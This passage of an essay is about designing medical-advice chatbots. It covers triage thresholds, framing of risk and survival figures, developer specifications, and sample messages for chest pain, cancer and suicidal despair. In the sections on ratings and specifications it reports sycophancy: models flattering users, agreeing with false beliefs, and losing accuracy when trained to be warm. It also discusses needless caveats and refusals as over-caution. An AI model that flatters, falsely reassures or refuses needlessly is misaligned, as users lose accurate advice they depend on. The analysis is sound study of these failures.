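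Instructions also go out of date because the model changes. OpenAI announced changes to the tone or style of ChatGPT's everyday models five times between 22 January and 28 May 2026. One, in March, reduced unnecessary caveats. At least two of the five also applied to the service through which other companies use the models. Suppose a company had told its chatbot to warn less because an earlier version hedged everything. After an update that itself reduced hedging, the same instruction might remove warnings that users need.

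### What developers write in their specifications

In the October 2025 version of its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) asks its models to be "rationally optimistic", which means grounded in reason but generally hopeful. Under this rule, models don't have to "put a cheerful spin on things" and shouldn't sugar-coat their answers. They should look for clear-headed ways to help, such as practical next steps.

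In the rule's example, a user who has practised drawing for a while complains of still being bad at faces. In the approved answer, the model agrees that faces are hard and suggests exercises, such as drawing only eyes for a few sessions. In the rejected answer, it tells the user that they are probably better than they think. Despite the rule's name, the example mostly teaches a model not to offer comfort it has no grounds for, which suits the case of the man with chest pain well. A model following the example would tell him to call an ambulance and explain that doctors can do a lot early on.

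But the rule covers only framing, not how large a risk should send someone to hospital. Examples from everyday life can also mislead a model in medicine. Elsewhere in the Model Spec, a user happily says she is going to be a lawyer, and OpenAI counts it as a mistake to congratulate her and then ask whether she is ready for all the work. That is fair for a future law student, but a woman with metastatic cancer might write just as happily that her new chemotherapy will cure her, and a model that had learned from the lawyer example could celebrate with her. Developers could reduce this risk by adding examples in which the user's good news is false.

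The Model Spec also states that the model should default to inaction when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. This makes sense for a program that might otherwise delete somebody's files. For a chatbot giving advice, inaction means leaving the question unanswered, and a man who gets no answer at one in the morning will probably stay in bed.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026. The company's summary of the revision mentions no change to the optimism rule, but it refers to some small changes without describing them. Two of the changes it describes are relevant to medical advice. OpenAI clarified how models should treat false or unsupported premises, such as the man's claim that his pain must be indigestion, and added a section on being clear about what a model can and can't do.

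Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, starts from honesty rather than optimism. Claude should be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic", and shouldn't tell even white lies. It may choose what to emphasise and frame things compassionately, as long as it doesn't mislead. So Claude may frame an estimate hopefully or soberly, but may not change the estimate to suit the framing. Doctors reached much the same position after they stopped hiding diagnoses from patients.

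The constitution also treats over-caution as a real harm. Anthropic describes failing to help as harmful in most cases, though sometimes justified, and its examples of over-caution include needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms. This helps counter the caution that protects a company from lawsuits. But likelihood alone is a poor test for the man with chest pain, who should seek care even at a 4% risk. A model that learned to discount unlikely harms in general, without weighing their severity, would give him worse advice.

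Forethought's draft is more about how people decide. It would have the model point out when a decision is unusually consequential and question how the person is making it. The draft compares answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini with the ones its author hoped for, and finds that the models often went straight into detailed analysis when they should have questioned how the person was deciding. This kind of question would help a family under pressure to stop life support on the second day, because they may not know that they can wait.

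The same habit could harm the man with chest pain, who needs to decide quickly and can do it alone. The draft allows for this by telling the model to answer when it has enough context. Its advice to drop a reframing that the model expects the user to find frustrating is harder to defend, as is its advice that the bar for raising a new consideration should depend partly on how receptive the user is. A man who has convinced himself that his pain is indigestion isn't receptive. A better test in the draft is whether the user would be thankful "either now or in hindsight", but 96 of 100 men with his risk would look back on a night wasted at the hospital. The model should base its advice on whether he would want to be sent to hospital, given the information they both have now.

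The draft took only a couple of days, and its author would want to check that the behaviour stays mostly within important decisions and doesn't make the model less helpful elsewhere. Any specification needs this kind of check, because a written rule affects users only as far as training makes the model follow it. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully reflect the Model Spec, and SpecEval tested several developers' models and also found failures.

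### What ratings teach a model

In medicine, training a model on ratings that users give straight after a conversation favours reassurance. If a chatbot tells 100 men with a 4% risk to rest until morning, 96 of them wake up well and may be grateful for a night's sleep. The other four might give it a terrible rating, but some may be unable to because they are in hospital or dead. If the chatbot sends all 100 to hospital, 96 of them have reason to complain about a wasted night.

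Raters also tend to reward agreement. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, analysed people's choices between pairs of model answers and found that matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. People sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one, and so did models trained to imitate human raters.

OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company traced this partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signals that limited sycophancy. Trials with a small number of users had favoured the update. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release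 process and went ahead.

Developers might hope to avoid this by training a model to change only the tone of its answers, not the facts. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, tried this in 2025. They had the answers in about 1,600 conversations rewritten to be warmer without changing their content, then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. They asked the original and warmer models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

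The warmer versions' error rates were about 7 percentage points higher on average. The gap grew to about 11 points when the user mentioned a false belief, and to about 12 when the user expressed sadness. Models trained to comfort users seem to have also learned to agree with them, especially when the users were sad.

Further training alone does not seem to explain the loss of accuracy, because models that the researchers trained in the same way to be cold kept their accuracy. The warmer models also did about as well as before on most standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a designer who checked only those tests would have missed the problem. Instructing a model to be warm reduced accuracy less than training it to be warm, and did so less consistently.

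These results don't show that all warmth makes a model unreliable, because they come from one training method, and a developer could reward accuracy at the same time as warmth. Warmth is also different from hopeful framing, since an adviser can give a grim prognosis warmly. The 7 points come from exam questions, so we can't infer from them how many more emergencies a warmer chatbot would miss. But people who consult a chatbot about a dying parent or a pain in the night are often sad or frightened, and many already have a theory of their own, so an audit after any change of tone should include cases written in that state of mind.

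Training on a judge model's ratings lets a developer reward something better than users' approval, for example whether the answer recommended the right level of urgency. The trained model also learns the judge's errors, such as the SpecEval judges' objection to CPR instructions.

### A fear module

The most ambitious proposal would build caution into the system's decision-making. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* (2025), from researchers at Comenius University in Bratislava, describes a "fear module" inspired by the amygdala, a part of the brain that responds to threats. Without feeling anything, the module would give extra weight to catastrophic outcomes, monitor for high risk and uncertainty, keep a record of past errors, and call in a clinician when a case looked too dangerous.

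In their main example, an AI assists with surgery on an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery of the brain. It estimates a 7% risk of catastrophic bleeding, which is above its limit, but the estimate is uncertain because the patient's anatomy is unusual. The module flags the case and leaves the decision to the surgeon instead of cancelling the operation.

The researchers have a good argument for making caution explicit. An AI that learns from doctors' past decisions also picks up their caution, to a degree that nobody chose or can easily see. If orthodontists tended to avoid a risky procedure, an AI trained on their records may avoid it too. A separate module for caution would let a hospital see how cautious the system is and adjust the level.

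An explicit threshold has the same advantage, and putting extra weight on catastrophes is another way of setting one. Suppose a designer counts a missed emergency as being as bad as 50 needless visits, and the module triples that weight. The ratio becomes 150 to 1, and the threshold falls from about 2% to 1/151, or about 0.7%. The designer could have chosen 0.7% directly. If she had already considered that the man might die when she chose 50, the module counts that possibility twice.

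The weight does more damage if a developer applies it while training the model to give probabilities. The researchers suggest heavy penalties for harmful outcomes during training. Suppose a developer makes cases that turn out to be emergencies count *w* times as much as other cases. Under the logarithmic score that developers commonly use, a model facing a true risk *p* does best by reporting

*q* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

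With *w* at 50, the man's 4% becomes 68%. A designer who didn't know about the weighting might also apply her usual 2% threshold, and the system would send in anyone whose true risk was above about one in 2,500.

The module's most useful addition is that it takes uncertainty into account. Imagine that the man's estimate is 1.5%, just below the threshold, but he hasn't said whether the pain gets worse when he climbs the stairs, and his answer would move the estimate to either 8% or 0.5%. Out of 1,000 such men, 15 have an emergency, and a system that used only the estimate would tell all 15 to stay at home. If it asked about the stairs first, it would send in about 133 men, 11 of them with an emergency, and miss four. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds already allow for such a question, but a chatbot with a single cutoff wouldn't ask it, so the researchers are right to want something more.

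To do this, the system has to measure its own uncertainty, and a chatbot's stated confidence is a poor measure of it. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* suggests more technical measures, which may work better than asking the model, but it describes the trigger in two incompatible ways. In some places, the module acts when either risk or uncertainty is too high. In another, it acts only when risk is high and confidence is low, which would let a dangerous plan through whenever the system's confidence was high.

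There is a worse problem in the formula that is supposed to combine these signals:

*U* = *w*₁*R* − *w*₂*B* − *w*₃*Q*

Here *R* is the risk, *B* the expected benefit, *Q* the uncertainty, and the *w*s are weights. The system calls a clinician when *U* falls below a set level. With positive weights, a higher risk raises *U* and makes a call less likely. For example, if every weight is 1, the level is zero, the benefit is 10 and the uncertainty is 5, a risk of 7 gives −8 and the system calls a clinician, but a risk of 20 gives +5 and it goes ahead without one. The researchers presumably meant to add the benefit and subtract the risk. The error is easy to fix, but a hospital that built the printed version would have a fear module that made the system less cautious as the danger increased. The researchers describe the framework as conceptual and untested, and acknowledge having no direct evidence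 that an AI with such a module would do better than one without it.

Pessimism is the dangerous error in one of the researchers' own examples. An emergency system detects ambiguous vital signs and waits for a doctor to confirm before it starts a life-saving treatment. No doctor is free, and the patient gets worse. The researchers would raise the trigger level in emergencies and have the system continue low-risk care while it waits. That could work for a patient already on a monitor. But a man alone in his bedroom has no low-risk care to continue and no clinician for the system to call. For him, escalation means going to hospital, which a system with an ordinary threshold can already recommend.

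For the patient in a coma, the module's effect depends on which outcome its designer calls a catastrophe. If it is death after doctors stop treatment too early, the module favours continuing. If it is survival with severe disability, the module favours stopping, and fear becomes a reason to give up on a patient who might have recovered. The memory of past errors makes this worse because hospitals can't discover when they have stopped treatment too soon, so the memory would mostly contain reasons to stop.

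The researchers recognise the danger of over-caution and suggest balancing fear with hope. The designer would then have to tune two hidden weights against each other, whereas the threshold formula needs only one ratio, which anyone can inspect. Two parts of the proposal are worth keeping because a threshold lacks them: checking for uncertainty, and flagging a case to a person who can find out more.

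### Who should be able to change the setting

OpenAI ranks the rules in its Model Spec by who can override them. (OpenAI calls the companies that build on its models "developers", but they appear here as deploying companies.)

| Level | Who can override a rule at this level | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Follow all applicable instructions |
| System | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
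| Developer | Deploying companies | Defaults for products built on the model |
| User | Users and deploying companies, if they do so explicitly | Be rationally optimistic |
| Guideline | Users and deploying companies, even by implication | Be warm; avoid excessive hedging |

Users should be able to change the tone of an answer, since some patients want the figures without any comfort. But the optimism rule also contains the ban on sugar-coating, so a frightened patient who asks for only good news could in principle switch off the ban along with the tone. Designers of medical advice systems should therefore put the protection against false reassurance in a separate rule that users can't cancel.

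Developers set some limits of this kind. OpenAI commits to giving people easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information in its own consumer products, but only encourages other companies to do the same. Anthropic goes further. Under its constitution, Claude should direct users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever the deploying company has instructed. This is the right kind of rule for a developer to set for everyone. A developer knows too little about local hospitals to choose each one's threshold, but it can make sure no product hides an emergency from its user.

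The deploying company is better placed to set the threshold because it may know how crowded the emergency department is and whether a nurse can take a call at night. But it may also have the wrong motives. An insurer that pays for hospital visits, for example, could raise the threshold to 10% and call the change a reduction in unnecessary care. The developer or a regulator should limit the range. The company should also have to state the ratio its threshold implies, which would be only nine to one for this insurer.

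Clinicians can justify exceptions that a company can't. When the woman with panic attacks describes the same tight chest every week, a doctor who has examined her heart could reasonably have the system respond with a breathing exercise and a short check for anything new. The exception should cover only those symptoms, so the ordinary threshold should apply again if she reports pain spreading down her arm. *Embedding Fear in Medical AI* similarly holds that a doctor or patient who accepts the risks should be able to override the system's hesitation, and that the system should log its recommendations so that others can judge them later.

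Users should also have some influence over the threshold, because they know things nobody else does about how each choice would affect them. A woman alone with three small children, two hours from a hospital, can tell the system about her situation, and it can help her find a safer plan than driving through the night. But she shouldn't be able to lower its estimate of the risk by saying she'd rather not go. The company, the clinician and the developer shouldn't be able to lower it either, except to correct a bias they have measured.

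Sometimes the user isn't the person in danger. When a daughter asks about her mother's life support, she can choose how much to hear and in what tone, because she is the one receiving the answer. But how bad it would be to stop treatment too early or continue it too long depends on what her mother would have wanted. If a system let the daughter's preference for hopeful answers guide its advice on treatment, it would be applying her setting to a decision about her mother's life.

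## Wording the advice

After a designer has set the threshold and decided who may change the tone, someone still has to write the advice or train a model to write it. The man with chest pain sees only a few lines on his phone, and he may stop reading after the first.

### Ask first, if there is time

A chatbot can use the clinicians' routine that Etkind and colleagues call "ask tell ask", which means asking before giving information and checking understanding afterwards. If a woman with metastatic cancer writes "What does this mean for me?", the chatbot can ask what her doctors have told her, and whether she wants a likely timescale or only a description of the treatment. Offering her those choices is probably better than asking whether she wants the whole truth, because the Swedish patients with brain tumours who wanted the truth meant different things by it.

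Checking what a patient has understood matters more for a chatbot than for a doctor, because the chatbot can't see her face. A question like "What will you tell your sister about this?" may reveal that she has read "treatable" as "curable".

Each reply should also be short. Fortunato and colleagues cite research in which patients with a poor prognosis remembered less of what they heard, and even less when the doctor discussed the prognosis at length. A written answer helps because a patient can reread it the next day.

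Relatives sometimes want to keep a prognosis from the patient. A few of the studies that Etkind and colleagues reviewed suggest talking to the patient and the family separately, while putting the patient's needs and consent first. A couple who share a phone can't easily have separate conversations with a chatbot, so the chatbot should ask who is reading before it gives a survival time.

None of this applies to the man with chest pain until he has called an ambulance.

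### Put the action first

In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (1965), Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets made students more likely to say they intended to get vaccinated, but no more likely to do so. Students were more likely to get vaccinated if they also received a map showing the health centre and a request to plan when to stop by. About 28% of those who received the map and a warning got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who received only a warning.

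There were only about 30 students in each of those groups, so the true difference could be much smaller. None of the students who received the instructions without a warning about tetanus went, so the warning still seems to have mattered. The study gives designers a reason to state the danger briefly and use the rest of the message for what to do. "This could be a heart attack, and heart attacks kill" alarms the man but gives him no step to take. In a wildfire, "Leave now by the coast road" is more useful than "Extreme danger in your area", provided the system knows the road is open.

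Putting reassurance before the warning is a subtler mistake. If there is a 4% chance that a man's symptoms come from his heart, "This is probably not your heart" is true, but if he wants a reason to stay in bed, he may stop reading there. A writer can check for this by asking whether someone who read only the first sentence would still be safe.

The wording should also make clear that the doubt is about the diagnosis and not the advice. At a risk of 4% and a threshold of 2%, it is very uncertain whether the man's heart is in trouble, but the recommendation that he go to hospital should be quite firm. "You may want to consider getting checked" makes the recommendation sound doubtful. A better wording is "Go to hospital now. I can't tell from here whether it's your heart."

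A medical answer that is reasonable for one complaint can easily become a bad template for others. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a user gets dizzy on standing up too quickly and asks what is wrong. The approved answer explains the likely cause, a drop in blood pressure, then suggests standing up slowly, and ends by advising the user to see a doctor if the dizziness is sudden, frequent or severe. That order suits a mostly harmless complaint. If a model used it for chest pain, the user would read about muscles and indigestion first, and would then have to decide whether the pain was severe enough to see a doctor.

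### Words and numbers

Writers often use words like "rare" or "likely" because they seem gentler than figures. In *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) tested such words on 120 people taking statins, which lower cholesterol. Some read that constipation was a "common" side effect and pancreatitis, a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas, a "rare" one. Others read the actual rates, 2.5% and 0.04%.

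People who read that constipation was "common" put its chance at 34% on average, while those who read the figure put it at 8%. For pancreatitis, the averages were 18% and 2%. Both groups guessed too high, but those who read words were much further off.

Writers don't agree on what such words mean either. In 1951 American intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who led the office that produced the warning, later asked his colleagues, who had all approved that sentence, what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

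The man might read "a small chance" of a heart attack as one in five, and probably go to hospital, or as one in a thousand, and probably go back to sleep.

A figure can be ambiguous too, if the reader doesn't know what it refers to. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer tells of a psychiatrist who warned patients that an antidepressant carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. Some thought they would have a problem in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He cleared up the misunderstanding by saying that three to five out of every ten patients have a problem.

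The best reason to write "4 in 100 people with symptoms like yours" is that it makes clear whom the number describes. A percentage is fine if the sentence does the same. In a 2011 randomised trial by Steven Woloshin and Lisa Schwartz comparing formats for drug information, readers understood percentages at least as well as frequencies. The bottom number should stay the same throughout the message, because many people find it hard to compare 1 in 25 with 1 in 40.

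The message should also give both outcomes, such as "about 4 in 100 have a heart problem that needs urgent treatment, and about 96 in 100 don't". The lung-cancer experiment suggested that readers rarely work out the other figure when given only one. Giving both still doesn't make the message neutral, because one has to come first. For someone who needs to act, that should be the number who need urgent treatment.

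### OpenAI's rule on uncertainty

OpenAI's instructions to its models seem to conflict with this advice. OpenAI tells them to express uncertainty whenever it would or should affect what the user does, and to be more explicit about it when the stakes are high. But it also tells them to use conversational language by default, such as "I think" or "It might be", and to avoid percentages unless the user asks for them. So a frightened user who doesn't know to ask for a number would get the kind of wording that varies most in meaning from one reader to another.

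The conflict is smaller if we separate a model's uncertainty about its own answer from uncertainty about quantities in the world. The restriction on percentages covers the model's uncertainty about its answer. For quantities in the world, the same rule allows round numbers and ranges, as in an example where a model estimates that 100–150 species of large animals died out in the last ice age. The restriction would therefore apply to "I'm 80% confident in this advice" but not to "About 4 in 100 people who call with chest pain have a heart problem that needs urgent treatment."

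OpenAI has a good reason to discourage the second kind of number, a model's stated confidence. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence was almost the same when it was wrong as when it was right, so showing that figure to users would have given them false precision. This reason doesn't apply to rates that researchers have measured.

The difference is harder to maintain for one man's risk, which depends both on what happened to other callers and on how well the model has understood him. A model that followed the rule strictly could decline to give him any figure. Designers of medical products should therefore explicitly tell the model to give known rates as numbers. They can do this without breaking the rule, because it is only a guideline. The rule's wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI has revised the document twice since then, and its summaries list no change to this rule.

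A range is worth the extra words when someone would plan differently at its two ends. The 13 cases among 280 callers in Alkmaar are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to about 8%. That whole range is above a threshold of 2%, so the man should go in either case, and "about 4 in 100" tells him enough.

### Best-case, typical and worst-case survival

Survival time is a clear case for giving a range. A woman who learns that her median survival is 12 months may hear that she will die in a year, although half the people in her position live longer and some live several times as long. Doctors often avoid giving the median, but their alternatives aren't much better. Van der Velden and colleagues cite research in which oncologists used vague phrases like "months to years" and tended to emphasise the best case.

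Belinda Kiely, an Australian oncologist, and colleagues worked out a simple alternative in 2011. They examined survival curves from 36 trials of chemotherapy for metastatic breast cancer and found that a doctor could estimate the rest of the curve by multiplying the median survival time by a quarter, a half, two and three. The table applies this to a median of 12 months. For comparison, the last column gives the result if the risk of dying stayed constant, so that the share alive after *t* months was 2^(−*t*/12).

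| Scenario | Of 100 similar people | Multiple of the median | Kiely's estimate | Constant risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 10 die sooner | ¼ | 3 months | 1.8 months |
| Typical, lower end | 25 die sooner | ½ | 6 months | 5.0 months |
| Typical, upper end | 25 live longer | 2 | 24 months | 24 months |
| Best case | 10 live longer | 3 | 36 months | 39.9 months |

About 10 of 100 people like her will die within three months, about 50 will live six months to two years, and about 10 will live three years or more. The other 30 will live either three to six months or two to three years.

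Patients seem to like this format. In 2013 Kiely and colleagues asked 505 people, most of whom had had cancer themselves, to compare the three scenarios with a median alone for an imaginary patient. More thought the scenarios would be helpful (93%, against 69% for the median) and would convey hope (68%, against 44%), and fewer thought they would upset people (24%, against 36%). For their own prognosis, 88% would want all three scenarios and 5% only the median.

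These opinions were about someone else's bad news, so they don't show how people feel on hearing their own. Van der Velden and colleagues did find that giving several survival scenarios improved people's understanding of the prognosis. The scenarios also appear to give patients a real reason to hope without making the odds sound better than they are, which honest doctors have struggled to do.

The multiples are less reliable than the format. If the monthly risk of death were constant, about 16 of 100 people would die within a quarter of the median survival time, not 10. Trials have fewer early deaths partly because they usually exclude people who are very ill. So three months is probably too optimistic a worst case for a patient too frail to join a trial.

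The error can be larger for newer treatments. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma receiving immunotherapy* compared the multiples with trial results for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. A quarter of the median survival time was an accurate worst case in four of five groups of patients on targeted drugs, which attack particular features of a tumour. It was not accurate in any of the ten groups on immunotherapy, which helps the immune system attack the tumour. Where the method failed for targeted drugs, more patients had died early than it predicted.

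This can happen when a drug works very well for some people. Suppose that 45 of 100 patients get no benefit and have a median survival of 6 months, while the other 55 have a median of 60 months, with the risk of death constant over time in each group. The median for all 100 is about 18 months, so the worst case calculated from the multiples is 4.5 months. But about 21 of the 100 will have died by then, twice as many as the patient would have been told to expect.

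A designer should therefore have the system take the scenarios from the survival curve for the patient's own cancer and treatment, and use the multiples only where nobody has published that curve. If nobody has published a median either, a doctor's estimate for the individual patient is a reasonable substitute, since patients whom doctors expected to live longer generally did so in the study by Stockler and colleagues. When the system gives a "worst case", it should also say that one person in ten does worse.

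### "I hope" and "I worry"

Some clinicians combine good and bad possibilities in a single sentence, such as "I hope the treatment gives you a good year, and I worry that it may be much less." Etkind and colleagues list this balance of hope and worry as one recognised way to discuss an uncertain prognosis. This wording lets the doctor support the patient without agreeing with the patient's forecast.

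Fortunato and colleagues explain why the two halves are compatible. Patients often have several hopes at once, some of them conflicting. A doctor can share the hope of a cure while helping the patient find others, such as staying independent for longer or dying with dignity. They also cite a social-science definition of hope as the belief that one can find routes to a goal and keep following them. By that definition, a practical next step gives people hope even if the odds are poor.

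They go further and suggest that unrealistic hopes rarely lead to real misunderstanding. That is hard to accept in general, because many of the patients in Weeks's 2012 survey didn't recognise that their chemotherapy was very unlikely to cure them. A system should support the hope of a cure only after it has said plainly that a cure is unlikely.

There is little evidence for the phrasing itself. The phrasing appears in the *Serious Illness Conversation Guide*, a script for clinicians that Rachelle Bernacki and colleagues tested in a randomised trial at a Boston cancer centre. In 2019 they reported that moderate or severe symptoms of anxiety or depression were about half as common 14 weeks later among patients in the guide group as among those receiving usual care. But the trial found no clear improvement in its main outcomes: whether patients received care that matched their goals and whether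 they felt at peace. The clinicians also received training and coaching, so we can't credit any one sentence with the benefit.

*Best Case/Worst Case* is a related tool that uses stories more than phrases or figures. Margaret Schwarze, a surgeon at the University of Wisconsin, and colleagues developed it for frail older people facing major surgery. The surgeon draws a line for each treatment, marks the best, worst and most likely outcomes, and describes what living through each would be like. Suppose an 84-year-old woman has a hole in her bowel. Her best case might be a month in hospital followed by life in a nursing home if she has surgery, or a few comfortable days with her family if she doesn't. If she has always dreaded nursing homes, she would learn much more from that comparison than from a survival rate.

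In a 2017 study of 25 surgeons and 32 patients, observers scored how well the surgeons involved patients in the decision, on a scale from 0 to 100. The median score rose from 41 before the surgeons learned the method to 74 afterwards. The change is large, but the study had no control group and did not measure whether patients made better choices. Schwarze's group has since designed randomised trials for people with kidney failure and for older people with serious injuries. These trials can better separate the effect of the method from the effect of surgeons trying harder.

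When a doctor who has examined a patient says "I'm worried", the patient learns something about her own case. She doesn't learn this from a chatbot that says the same words, so the chatbot should give the reason for concern instead, for example "It's reasonable to hope for a good year, and it makes sense to prepare for less, because about 10 in 100 people die within three months."

The best-case and worst-case stories also need fixed definitions. A model asked for a best case could describe a recovery that happens to one patient in a thousand without saying anything false. The designer can prevent this by requiring the best and worst cases to be equally likely, for instance 10 in 100 each.

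### Three messages

For the man with chest pain, the chatbot could write:

> Call an ambulance now, and don't drive yourself. Chest pressure can come from the heart even if it's mild and started after a meal. About 4 in 100 people with symptoms like yours have a heart problem that needs urgent treatment, and about 96 in 100 don't. I can't tell from here which group you're in, but a hospital can, and early treatment works well. Unlock the front door and sit down while you wait.

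This message passes because its first sentence would be enough to protect him if he read nothing else. It also addresses his most likely excuse, the heavy dinner, and the hope it offers is a reason to go. Its weakest part is the 96, which might persuade a few people to stay in bed. Nobody has tested that, so a designer could reasonably save both figures for a second message, sent after the man has called. If he replies that it's only indigestion, the chatbot should repeat the first sentence without softening it.

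The woman with metastatic cancer has said that she wants the timescale in numbers, and her treatment has a median survival of 12 months:

> Half of the people who start this treatment for your cancer live longer than about 12 months, and half live less. Out of 100 people, about 10 die within 3 months, about 50 live for between 6 months and 2 years, and about 10 live for 3 years or more. The treatment can give you more time, but it's very unlikely to cure the cancer. You can hope to be among those who live longest and still deal now with anything that can't wait 3 months. Your oncologist knows things about you that these figures leave out. Would you like help preparing questions for them?

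This message is acceptable only because she asked. The same words would be cruel to someone who had come to check a prescription. The message would also be unacceptable, whatever its tone, if the 12-month figure came from a trial of much fitter patients.

A cautious company might prefer a disclaimer in place of advice: "I'm not a doctor and can't predict how long anyone will live. Please speak to your care team." OpenAI requires a concise disclaimer on medical, legal and financial questions, but it rejects an answer about buying shares that is little more than a disclaimer. If the system has no figures for her cancer, it should say so and suggest what to ask: "How long do most people in my situation live, and what would be a good or a bad outcome?"

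The last message is for someone in the United States who writes that everything is ruined and asks whether things can ever improve:

> I'm sorry it hurts this much. Yes, things can get better, even if that feels impossible tonight. Are you thinking about killing yourself? If you are, call or text 988 now to reach a crisis counsellor, and ask someone you trust to stay with you. Other people have felt certain that nothing would ever change, and have come through it. I can't promise when it will ease. What has today been like?

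The message gives no odds because nobody can meaningfully estimate the chance that this person's life will improve. The evidence supports saying only that it "can". The crisis line comes after the answer to the person's question, so that the referral doesn't read as a way of ending the conversation. If the person had already described a plan to die, the crisis line and the trusted person would have to come first. The sentence about other people is based on the suicide-prevention trials, in which stories of getting through a crisis slightly reduced suicidal thoughts.

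Leaving out a direct question about suicide would be a serious mistake, because what the person needs next depends on the answer. Some designers would leave it out for fear of planting the idea, but when Dazzi and colleagues reviewed the research in 2014, they found no study in which asking about suicide significantly increased suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI gives three examples of failing replies to a similar message from a user who may be suicidal. One opens with "I am not a therapist", one tells the user there is much to live for and it's important to be positive, and one says the model isn't comfortable and changes the subject. The cheerful reply tells people in despair how they ought to feel and suggests nothing they can do, yet it is the most tempting of the three because it sounds hopeful.

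The message above would fail in a country where 988 doesn't reach a crisis line. The product has to supply the right local number, and prompt the user for their location if needed.

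## Recording the choice and reviewing it

A hospital manager who reads the message to the man with chest pain can't tell who decided that a 4% risk was enough to send him in, or why. She needs a written record detailed enough that she can dispute a particular number or rule instead of complaining that the service is too cautious.

Writing the choice down also helps the people who make it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that the company's staff can often agree on how a model should behave, especially once they describe the trade-offs precisely enough to make their disagreements concrete. A published rule also lets outsiders tell a malfunction from a decision. Suppose the service tells a woman with a 1.5% risk to wait, and she turns out to be having a heart attack. If the record gives a threshold of 2%, her family can see that the service did what its designers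 intended and that their objection is to the threshold.

### A completed record

This record describes an imaginary version of the symptom-advice service, with invented figures.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Decision | Whether an adult with chest pain should go to hospital now, or rest and call a doctor in the morning |
| People affected | About 50,000 users a year, some 2,000 of them with acute coronary syndrome, and other patients at the region's 12 emergency departments |
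| Cost ratio | One missed emergency counts as 50 needless visits. Six patients, three emergency doctors and two hospital managers set the ratio. Their answers ran from 20 to 200, with a median of 50. The company had no vote. |
| Threshold | 2% |
| Framing rules | Put the action first. Give both figures, starting with the number in danger. Users may change the tone or decline the figures, but can't change the estimate or the recommendation. |
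| Test | Messages based on the records of 7,500 past callers, 300 of whom had acute coronary syndrome |
| False reassurance | 9 of 300 emergencies (3.0%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 5.6%), or about 60 a year. Six more if the user insists it's indigestion. |
| False alarms | 4,320 of the 7,200 other callers (60%), or about 28,800 a year |
| Groups for whom it does worse | It missed 6 of 110 emergencies in women (5.5%) and 3 of 190 in men (1.6%). The difference could be due to chance. A larger test is under way. |
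| Interests at stake | An insurer pays for the service and saves money when users stay at home. The company fears lawsuits over misses, and loses users who feel it sent them in for nothing. Local hospitals are often full in winter. |
| Dissent | One hospital manager wanted a ratio of 20 because of winter queues. One patient wanted 200. |
| Review | After any death of a user whom the service told to wait; after any change of model or instructions; if the share of users sent in during a week differs from 61% by more than 5 points; if the estimated miss rate passes 5%; and every 12 months |

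An outsider can check the threshold by comparing it with a higher and a lower one. Suppose that raising it to 3% would have spared 731 needless visits in the test but missed 19 more emergencies, which is 38 visits spared for each extra miss. Lowering it to 1% would have caught five more emergencies but caused 395 more needless visits, or 79 for each extra emergency caught. Someone who accepts 50 needless visits to catch one emergency should reject both changes. The company should publish these two comparisons with the record. The annual totals can't replace them, because totals give only averages, and the choice of threshold is a decision about people near it. From the totals, one newspaper could set 28,800 needless visits against 60 misses and call the service absurdly cautious. Another could point out that the service catches 1,940 emergencies a year, with only 15 needless visits for each,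 and call it too lax.

The entry on dissent shows who would have received different advice if the vote had gone another way. At the manager's ratio of 20, the threshold would be about 4.8%, and the man with a 4% risk would have stayed at home. At the patient's ratio of 200, the service would send in anyone with a risk above about 0.5%.

This record also has a gap. The test counts only acute coronary syndrome, but chest pain can also come from a torn aorta or a clot in the lung. Some of the "false alarms" may therefore have been real emergencies of another kind, and some of the people counted as correctly told to wait may not have been safe.

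If the higher miss rate in women turns out to be real, the service probably underestimates their risk, in which case the company should correct the estimate. A lower threshold for women might catch the same people, but the record would then imply that a missed heart attack matters more in a woman than in a man, which nobody on the panel believes.

### Documents that could hold the record

The company can put most of these entries into documents it may have to write anyway. None of the main documents requires it to state which error it chose to risk.

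The best place to record the choice is probably the risk management file required by ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. The 2019 edition requires a manufacturer to decide in advance which risks are acceptable, identify how the device could harm people, estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks, and keep collecting information once the device is in use. The results go into the file. For the imaginary service, the chance that a user has an emergency that goes undetected is 4% × 3%, or about 1 in 830. If one in ten such misses caused a death, the file would list a risk of one death for every 8,300 users.

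The company could enter false alarms in the same file as a separate source of harm. But ISO 14971 doesn't require a ratio between false alarms and misses, so the company could cut its misses to zero by sending everyone to hospital, as long as it judged the extra visits acceptable. The standard is more useful on disclaimers because it ranks ways of reducing risk, with safer design first and information for the user last, so a company can't treat "this is not medical advice" as a substitute for better triage.

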